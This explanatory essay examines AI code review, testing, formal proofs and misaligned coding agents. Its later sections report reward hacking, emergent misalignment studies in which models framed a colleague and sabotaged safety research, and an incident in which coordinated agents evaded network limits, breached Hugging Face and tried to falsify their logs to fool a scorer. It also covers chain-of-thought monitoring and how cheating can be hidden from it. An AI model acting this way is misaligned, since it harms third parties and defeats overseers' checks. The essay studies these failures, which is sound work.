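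Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does the work. A manager can ask an employee why she made a decision, and the employee usually remembers and cares about her reputation. The manager can't rely in the same way on an agent's explanation, such as the one given after the PocketOS deletion. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents named the person who requested the change, and 14 percent named the person who approved it. If the requester is accountable, an engineer who requests fifty changes a day may have to answer for code that nobody has read.

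Somebody has to be able to examine the code when the tests and summaries aren't enough. Agarwal and colleagues expect that a team that reviews only the intent and architecture will understand its system less and less, even if everyone pays close attention. A programmer they quote compares this kind of review to "tasting the dish" without reviewing the recipe. Engineering managers have usually written software for years before they supervise others, and they can call on people who still write it. If junior engineers go straight to supervising agents, a company will have to give them that experience some other way.

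One quick way would be to keep reading a little of the code that seems safe. In the example, reading 400 randomly chosen lines from the other 6,400 would take each engineer 8 more minutes a day. The engineers would get regular practice at finding flaws, and if serious ones turned up, the team would learn that it was skipping the wrong code.

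## Can AI reviewers, tests and proofs replace human review?

When engineers can't read all the code their agents write, a company can have another agent read each change, run tests on it, or, for some programs, have a computer check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. On some teams, agents and tests already do most of the checking. Proofs are still rare, but they come closest to removing the need for anyone to read the code.

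### How an AI review runs

Anthropic sells a version of the review system it uses on its own code. Suppose an agent has repaired the export button so that customers now get a link by email. Based on the description in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review would go roughly like this:

1. When the pull request opens, the system starts several agents. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that five to ten of them run in parallel with slightly different tasks. One might look for errors in the logic while another follows the changed code into other files.
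2. Each agent reports possible bugs without seeing what the others found.
3. The system checks each finding and drops the ones that don't hold up.
4. It merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the lines concerned. One comment might warn that anybody who has the link can open the file without logging in.
5. The author fixes the bug or explains why the code should stay as it is.

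A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Wu's team deliberately chose an expensive design. The team plotted the number of bugs found against the number of agents used, and picked a setting that found a very high share of the bugs.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before the company introduced the system to 54 percent by March 2026. The agents found something in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31 percent of those shorter than 50. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken logins for a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

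These are a company's figures about its own product, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a real bug. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored other wrong findings without marking them. Bugs that caused past incidents are a better test, and Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The checks in place at the time missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a real gain, though the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

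### The Claude Code team

The team that builds Claude Code has gone further than most in handing review to agents. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains why. The number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. In Claude Code's separate codebase, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September. The team wants most of these pull requests to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents.

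Claude runs the tests before it opens a pull request, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Once the pull request is open, some agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. An AI classifier then sorts the change by risk, which determines how many people have to approve it. A Japanese summary of the process, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives the levels:

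| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use only | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for another person's approval even when the risk level doesn't require it. After the merge, Anthropic's employees usually try new features before customers do, and engineers can switch off a faulty feature without releasing a new version.

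The team withdrew human reviewers gradually, Wu told Willison (2026) in July in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for files where the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the automated reviewer's test cases, so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same problem.

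A perfect record over a small number of changes is limited evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer that misses a problem in 1 percent of changes has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 changes without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 30,000 changes a day, the same reviewer would miss about 300 problems daily.

From June to September, the share of Claude Code's merged pull requests that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The number of reverts could still rise if the team merged many more pull requests. For example, reverting 3 percent of 1,000 pull requests means 30 reverts, while reverting 1.8 percent of 2,000 means 36. The average change would be safer, but users could still encounter as many faults as before. The revert rate also excludes faults the team handled by switching off a feature or repairing it in a later change. Better review may not be the only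 reason for the drop, because the models writing the code may also have improved over the summer.

The process has also had problems. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post about the system, reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that the team acknowledges one control is still missing.

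InfoQ also reports the team's claim that nobody understands the whole codebase. That is true of most large programs, but on a conventional team somebody usually knows each part well. Wu told O'Reilly that engineers are still expected to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now, because otherwise they couldn't rule out unknown security flaws or respond quickly to incidents. When a low-risk change needs no approval from anyone else, that expectation falls on its author alone, and nobody checks whether the author has met it.

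### The argument for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that most code changes no longer need a human reviewer. He bases this on three claims, which he supports with earlier research instead of a new experiment.

The first argument is that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. People are better at spotting untidy code than deep errors in logic, and one study at Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". An agent can consider the whole file, its tests and its history together, and it doesn't get tired. Monperrus argues that agents can also spread knowledge by explaining every change in writing.

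This claim is weakest on spreading knowledge. The research Monperrus cites against human reviewers also finds that much of the value of their reviews comes from passing on knowledge. A colleague who has to approve a change has a reason to learn how it works, but nobody has to read an explanation that an agent has stored. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some conversations in which people learn from each other, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

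His second claim is that making people review everything agents write won't work. He says reviewers approve plausible code because checking it properly takes too much effort, and the queue grows anyway. He is right that the queue grows. A Harvard study found that the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days as AI increased the amount of code, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. This is a strong objection to reviewing every change, but it doesn't show that people add nothing when they have time to review a few changes properly.

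The third claim is that human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on it, and as agents get better, they leave fewer bugs for people to find. Suppose people spend half an hour on each of 1,000 changes that agents have already reviewed, at $100 an hour, and find two more bugs. Each bug then costs $25,000 to find. That is far too much to pay to find a misaligned button, but worth paying to find a flaw that would have exposed every customer's financial records. Whether the claim holds depends on how serious the remaining bugs are.

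Monperrus also overstates the convenience of agents' reviews when he calls them "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes, and a language model can give different answers when it reviews the same change twice. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at $20 each would cost $600,000 a day.

He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. This is less radical than his title suggests and close to what the Claude Code team does. Both approaches rely partly on an AI system to recognize which changes need human approval, and it could miss a dangerous change that looks as harmless as a reworded email.

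An attacker could also hide a sentence in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, known as prompt injection, and that human reviewers don't have it.

### What developers do with agents' comments

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95 percent of the comments by agent reviewers pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. People made many comments of this kind too, but 31 percent of their comments on human-written code were questions meant to help them understand the change. Another 4 to 6 percent of people's comments passed on knowledge about the project. Agents mostly served one or two of the purposes of review in these projects,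 although they may be able to serve all of them, as Monperrus says.

Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the 25,673 code suggestions that people made and 16.6 percent of the 88,011 that agents made. That comes to about 14,500 suggestions from people and 14,600 from agents. Agents were just as productive by this measure, but developers had to deal with some 73,000 agent suggestions that they didn't use.

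Some of the unused suggestions had still pointed to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues read 383 unused suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7 percent, the suggested code was wrong. In 24 percent, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the agent's comment had still been useful.

Agents look better in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. Project members resolved 72.9 percent of Copilot's comments, 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 54.8 percent of Codex's. These rates are much higher than the 16.6 percent Zhong and colleagues found, mainly because the two studies count different things. A comment is resolved once someone marks the discussion as finished, whether or not the code has changed. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the code became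 more like it and stayed that way after the merge.

Comments left unresolved weren't always failures. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that developers had accepted the agent's point in 114 of them. The most common reason for rejecting a suggestion, in 112 cases, was that the code was written that way on purpose. One agent objected to how a program handled a missing value, but the team had discussed it and wanted the program to stop with an error. Another 67 suggestions were incorrect.

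An agent can't learn from the code what a team decided in a private discussion. The team can write such decisions down. According to @IT, the Claude Code team has a file in which the people responsible for each area tell the reviewer what matters there. But someone still has to know the reasons for the decisions and keep the file up to date.

Neither study measured how many bugs the agents missed, which matters most if nobody else will review the code. They also provide little evidence about agents reviewing other agents' work. Only 928 of the conversations in Zhong and colleagues' data began with an agent commenting on agent-written code, and in 94 percent of those, the agent was reviewing its own work.

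### When reviewers share blind spots

An agent reviewing its own code may miss what it missed when writing it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on copied vulnerabilities, agents asked to review their own code found the flaw about 70 percent of the time. Adding more reviewers would do little to lower the 30 percent miss rate if they all miss the same bugs.

Take 1,000 bugs and three reviewers who each miss 30 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, the number that all three miss is

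1,000 × 0.3³ = 27

or 2.7 percent. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 200 of the bugs are invisible to every copy. Each copy still misses 300 bugs overall, so it misses 100 of the other 800, or 12.5 percent. The three copies together miss

200 + 800 × 0.125³ ≈ 202

That is about 20 percent, more than seven times as many as before. Ten copies would still miss the same 200 bugs. A company can't tell which of these situations it is in from one reviewer's record, because each reviewer misses 30 percent in both. It would have to compare which bugs different reviewers miss.

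Similarly, voting helps catch a bug only if each copy is more likely than not to recognize it. If three copies vote, the majority will recognize a real bug about 90 percent of the time when each has an 80 percent chance, but only about 35 percent of the time when each has a 40 percent chance, which is slightly worse than asking one copy. Voting is good at removing false alarms, but it can also discard a correct report of a subtle bug that only one copy understood.

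The same model does seem to repeat its mistakes. Paddo had models redo real changes from past work, then ran the original tests on the results. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. If Opus had a 30 percent chance of failing a given test on each run, independently of the other runs, it would fail that test in all four less than 1 percent of the time. With enough tests, some streaks will happen by luck, and paddo probably chose striking ones. But at several settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also left out the same instruction for users in all four runs, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs.

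On these grounds, paddo criticizes the Claude Code team for describing a process in which every AI reviewer is Claude. In five weeks of paddo's work, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files. The count is rough and comes from one programmer's logs. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review. Paddo also did not compare these reviews with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Claude judged which of the other models' findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them.

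A second company's model is still worth adding because it costs little and is unlikely to miss exactly the same bugs, though it may miss some of them. If it can detect only half of the 200 bugs that the first model can't, at least 100 will remain. Churilov found invented package names that appeared in the answers of five models from four companies, which shows that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Monperrus also recognizes this problem and suggests using different models, including specialized ones for security.

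Human reviewers also miss bugs, sometimes the same ones. But a person has learned from different experiences than a language model has, including conversations with customers that nobody wrote down. So a human reviewer who misses half of all bugs could plausibly catch some that ten copies of a better AI reviewer would miss. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with current agents.

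### Delegating supervision as well

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote a system for scheduling, payroll and note-taking, and also did most of the checking. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't have written the system herself, and reading the code was never a realistic way for her to control it.

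She kept control in other ways. She approved each plan before an agent carried it out, tried the result in a private copy of the system and decided what went live. The agents had no access to the live data. A separate agent reviewed each change, and others searched the wider system for problems. For hard decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them one another's answers.

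This worked fairly well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The checks on less visible parts of the system sometimes failed without her knowing:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and reported no failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
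- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a broken one and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

A pass rate can mislead when it leaves out checks that never ran. If 100 checks should run, 20 never start and 78 of the other 80 pass, the report gives a pass rate of 97.5 percent, even though only 78 percent of the intended checks passed. An agent that summarizes the report accurately will give its readers the same false impression.

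Ferris and Bonilla studied one project through two interviews and its records, and they don't claim that it was secure or had fewer defects than usual. Engineers also build monitors that fail like this, so the case doesn't show that agents are worse at building them. As the case shows, adding another checker may not settle whether the system works, because each one raises new questions, such as whether it ran, what it looked at and what it can do if it is wrong. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

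### What tests can take over

Most programs accept far more inputs than any set of tests can try. A function that takes two standard 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴) possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years.

Somebody therefore has to choose which inputs to test. If the agent that wrote the export button also writes its tests and overlooks empty accounts, neither the code nor the tests will account for them. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models given faulty code write tests that are less accurate and find fewer bugs. Both problems can occur without the agent trying to game the tests.

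The woman in their case study learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated to see whether the tests would catch them. Mutation testing is a systematic version of this. If a team plants 50 small faults in a program and its tests catch 45, the tests are too weak around the other five, even though they all passed on the original code. An agent can plant the faults and run the tests overnight, which makes this kind of checking much less work for people.

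With good enough tests, agents can make changes that would once have been too risky. In 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on, moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Experienced programmers have long warned against rewriting a working program from scratch, because the new version tends to lose years of small fixes. But Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, told Willison that he now favors rewrites if there is a good test suite.

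Bun is well suited to this approach because its tests can check what happens when it runs JavaScript, whatever language Bun itself is written in. An agent can rewrite one part, run the tests, fix what fails and continue. Where the tests leave questions open, developers can run the same input through the old and new versions and compare the results. Anthropic appears to have started shipping Claude Code with the Rust version of Bun to all users on June 17. A few weeks later, Shihipar said that it "works great", but he is not a neutral judge and it was still early to rule out rare faults.

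Shihipar also pointed out that a codebase is a specification, and sometimes the only one, because nobody knows everything it does. A team can use that specification to rewrite an old program, but not to build a new feature. Even in a rewrite, tests may miss behavior that users rely on, like the accidental order of the five words in Google's example. They may also preserve an old bug, because the new version is supposed to match the old one. And code can pass its tests without anyone understanding it.

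Rust's compiler also provides a different kind of protection. Except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, it rejects code that could misuse memory in certain ways, such as reading data that the program has already discarded. Its guarantee against these errors covers every possible input, which makes it a modest example of what formal proof can do.

### What proofs can take over

Suppose the bookkeeping service wants to be sure that an export never includes another customer's invoices. Its tests might try this with 20 accounts. A proof would cover every account and every combination of invoices that its specification allows. With a coding agent, the work could go like this:

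1. Someone states the requirement in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to check.
2. The agent writes the program and a proof that it meets the requirement.
3. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program, goes through every step of the proof. If a step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the agent tries again.

People can use a proof checker without trusting the agent, and the checker doesn't have a language model's blind spots. Even a thousand failed attempts by the agent waste only time and computing power. The company does need to rely on the checker, but people can examine it once and use it for many programs.

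Writing the proofs used to require rare expertise, but language models have become much better at it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, 44 percent in Verus, a system for proving things about Rust code, and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of the languages. The results are also more than a year old, and current models can probably do better. But most of the tasks were small, and every one came with a finished specification, which engineers don't get when a customer reports a broken button.

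Ferris and Bonilla point out that compilers are an encouraging precedent. Before FORTRAN appeared in 1957, programmers wrote much of their machine code by hand. Once compilers wrote it for them, checking every instruction became impractical, and researchers developed proofs, standard test suites and randomized tests to check the compilers instead. One result was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly.

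In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including the partly verified CompCert, with huge numbers of randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but none in the translation steps that CompCert's proof covered. Some of CompCert's bugs were in a part without a proof. Others arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one.

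Coding agents have a harder job than compilers. A C compiler works from a detailed definition of the language, while an agent often has to work out what a vague request means. Agents also act on live systems and may change the tests used to check their work.

### Who checks the specification?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose the bookkeeping service wants exports sorted by date, and someone specifies that each invoice must be dated no later than the next one. A program that always produces an empty file meets this requirement. To exclude it, the specification must also require that the file contain all the customer's invoices, each exactly once.

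That mistake is easy to spot, but others aren't. Engineers could prove that every export contains only the right customer's invoices, and the service could still email a link that anyone can open. The specification has no rule about who can download the file, because whoever wrote it didn't think of that. Adding the rule would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that it's missing. An AI reviewer could help, but if the same model wrote the specification, it may overlook the rule again.

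Checking specifications could still be much less work than checking code. The ten engineers in the earlier example could read 3,000 lines a day while their agents wrote 8,000. If a specification were a tenth as long as the code, they would have only 800 lines to read and could spend almost four times as long on each line. But for many programs, the specification would have to cover so many special cases that it would be almost as long and complicated as the code. Some requirements, such as a page being easy to use, are also hard to put into formal language.

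Agents can help people judge a specification by finding cases where its consequences might surprise them. One such case might be a December invoice that the bookkeeping service refunds in January. Once someone has decided which year's tax total should change, an agent can write the rule, the program and the proof. But that decision is the kind the firm's last engineer had to make in the earlier example, and if a person gets it wrong, the proof will guarantee that the program computes the wrong total.

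## What if the model writing the code is misaligned?

Tests and code review are meant mainly to catch honest mistakes, but a model that has learned reward hacking may write code that only looks like an honest attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass a test.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the lines of an invoice. The tests check that 10 and 20 give 30, and that 5, 5 and 7 give 17. The model could write code that adds the numbers, or code that returns 30 for the first test's inputs, 17 for the second's, and 0 for everything else. Both programs pass and earn a reward of 1, so training makes both approaches more likely, even though a customer would want only the first.

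Training favors cheating most strongly when a task has no honest solution. Suppose somebody mistyped the second test, so that it expects 18. Seven of eight attempts add the numbers correctly and fail, while the eighth returns 18 for that test and passes. Under the scoring method described earlier, the cheat gets about +2.65, the highest score possible in a group of eight. Each honest attempt gets about −0.38, so training makes honest work less likely.

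In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured cheating with tasks of this kind, whose tests contradict the instructions. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can modify, on coding tasks with loopholes, and its rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. They had first taught other copies a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. Those copies also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. The rules still helped somewhat on short written tasks unlike the training, where these copies cheated less than the original model.

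Models also find ways to cheat in the labs' own training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing its code, by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. The agent found a way to reach the hidden code, copied it into its answer and earned the reward, so training reinforced the trick. OpenAI says most of its models' cheating is finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) also describes a model that was given a real bug in Django, the web framework, and looked up the developers' own fix in the project's history and applied it.

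Developers can close such loopholes. The Maco-RL team deleted the revealing history and spare copies of the code, and restored the original test files before scoring. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recommends storing tests where the model can't edit them and penalizing any attempt to change them. But a team can close only the loopholes it knows about. It can also be hard to decide what counts as cheating, because finding a shortcut is often what a good engineer should do.

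### Does cheating spread to other behavior?

A model that cheats on tests might still be harmless in every other way. Anthropic published a study in November 2025 that suggests otherwise. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe its design, which they copied:

1. Tell a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that describe them.
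2. Train it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats work. Anthropic used environments from the training of its commercial models.
3. Once the model cheats regularly, test how it behaves in unrelated situations.

According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that had learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training a model in one narrow fault changes its behavior much more broadly.

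The most reliable remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it didn't develop the wider misbehavior. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against people's wishes picks up some of that conduct too. Telling the model it may cheat would break that association.

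Golechha and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four open models. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. One of the worst runs had an overall misalignment rate of 12.8 percent, much of it from a scenario in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. The model framed a colleague in 65 percent of attempts. If the overall rate is a plain average of the six tests, as the published numbers suggest, this scenario accounts for about 85 percent of it, and the other five tests average 2.4 percent. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned.

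Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which they trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. In the runs where it had permission to cheat, it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from giving permission.

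Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model advance permission to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A developer who judged the model by its stated opinions would have expected the documents to improve its score.

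In all three studies, the researchers told the models about the cheats beforehand, which a lab wouldn't normally do. The open models are also much weaker than the ones labs use to write code. The experiments are good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model worse in other ways, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident began with tasks that many agents couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to retrieve secret data using only that flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

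Some of the flaws unintentionally gave no access to the data. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

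Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data without attacking the programs. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the data and received full marks.

The agents organized projects to deceive the scorer they imagined. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. They hoped to find clues in records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face, so they got in with login details that people had left exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in the company's software. About 700 agents took part. By July 13 they had gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

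METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI instead says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Both are forms of reward hacking, but METR's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks, because an agent that looks up a solution is at least trying to submit the right answer, while these agents already had the right answer and were trying to make it look as if they had earned it.

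The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small trials of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they were trying to fool people.

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact their report. But METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The agreed questions didn't include how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

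### Could it happen in everyday coding?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. In preliminary tests, agents with the instructions and harness that Codex customers use were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI also found that the automated reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

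These are good reasons not to expect an agent that is repairing an export button to attack another company. But a hundredfold reduction doesn't remove the risk. If agents would do this in 10 percent of sessions without the reduction, they would still do it in one session out of 1,000 with it.

The behavior also began with ordinary office work, and nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open, and it tried to get around the network restrictions. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Engineers deal with broken links and missing files all the time.

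None of the three causes OpenAI names is rare. OpenAI acknowledges it can't easily ensure that every task in a huge training run can be solved as intended. It wants models that persist, and it trains them to work together. The same causes had led to trouble before July. Agents got around the network restrictions in May, and in late June they took over the service for installing software.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Around May 26, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on July 7. It didn't detect the new activity until July 19, three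 days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

### When models build the checks on other models

When agents write code at an AI lab, they create a risk that most software companies don't face:

1. Models write much of the software that trains, tests and monitors other models.
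2. Some of the faults or unwanted choices in that software go unnoticed.
3. Those faults affect later models and weaken the means of checking them.

This argument holds even if no model has a secret plan. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 training tasks, and 100 of them have tests that a model can pass by cheating. The next model learns to cheat on those tasks, then writes some flawed tests itself. If each flawed task leads to 1.5 new ones in the next set and checks remove half of them, the number of flawed tasks falls from 100 to 75 and then to 56. If checks remove only a fifth, it rises to 120 and then 144. These rates determine whether faults die out or accumulate, and nobody has measured them.

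Models already do much of this work at the leading labs, and much of the checking. The transcripts from the July incident were so long that METR had to read them using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. METR noticed no deliberate lies but can't rule them out.

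A lab can have people write or read the code that matters most. The code that decides whether a model passes a safety test may be only a small fraction of everything the agents produce, so a team could check it line by line even if it couldn't read the rest. This would help less with faults elsewhere that affect the test indirectly, such as a bug that leaves some results out of the data.

People disagree more about how much misbehavior goes unnoticed. The known cases have mostly been crude. The July agents, for example, discussed cheating openly and crashed a service they depended on. Tests, reviewers and security tools also overlap, so one may catch a fault that another misses. On the other hand, OpenAI discovered some of its models' cheating in training only when it searched old records after the incident, and nobody can tell from the known cases how many others remain undiscovered.

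Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a codebase and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the faults on the second team's list. If it also found two-thirds of all faults, there are 60 in total, of which the two teams together found 50 and missed 10. If the teams share blind spots, as two copies of one model might, the real number of missed faults is higher.

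OpenAI's investigation shows how faults in training can change a model. The prototype's training overlapped with the period when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. During one of the training runs that contributed to it, agents probed systems outside their task more often. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, and the prototype's agents had built another within two days. OpenAI has since stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it. But nobody appears to have documented the whole loop, in which faulty code written by one model makes its successor worse. A lab that finds such a fault can also go back to an earlier model and repeat the training.

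In a more alarming version of the argument, a model deliberately shapes its successors. It would need to keep the same aim across thousands of separate sessions and hide it in all of them. Nobody has shown this in a deployed model. The July agents did cooperate across sessions, and one handed its unfinished research to another that had more time left. But they shared an aim because OpenAI had given them similar tasks, and they wrote about it openly.

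*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, working as agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These cases show that current models can act this way, but not how often they do, and sabotaging one task is very different from pursuing a hidden aim for months.

The labs judge the present danger to be limited. Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence for this more than the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

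### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check this text for cheating. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which this caught reward hacking in coding far better than monitoring the agents' actions alone. It would probably have worked in July too, because the agents wrote plainly about faking records. METR found them oddly unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, and suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write there.

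OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for. Before the incident, it had mostly monitored its staff's use of coding agents, rather than training runs and tests like the ones that went wrong.

Monitoring works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The 2025 experiment also found that penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Other training can cause the same problem by accident. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model worked toward an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when the training method held the model closer to its earlier behavior.

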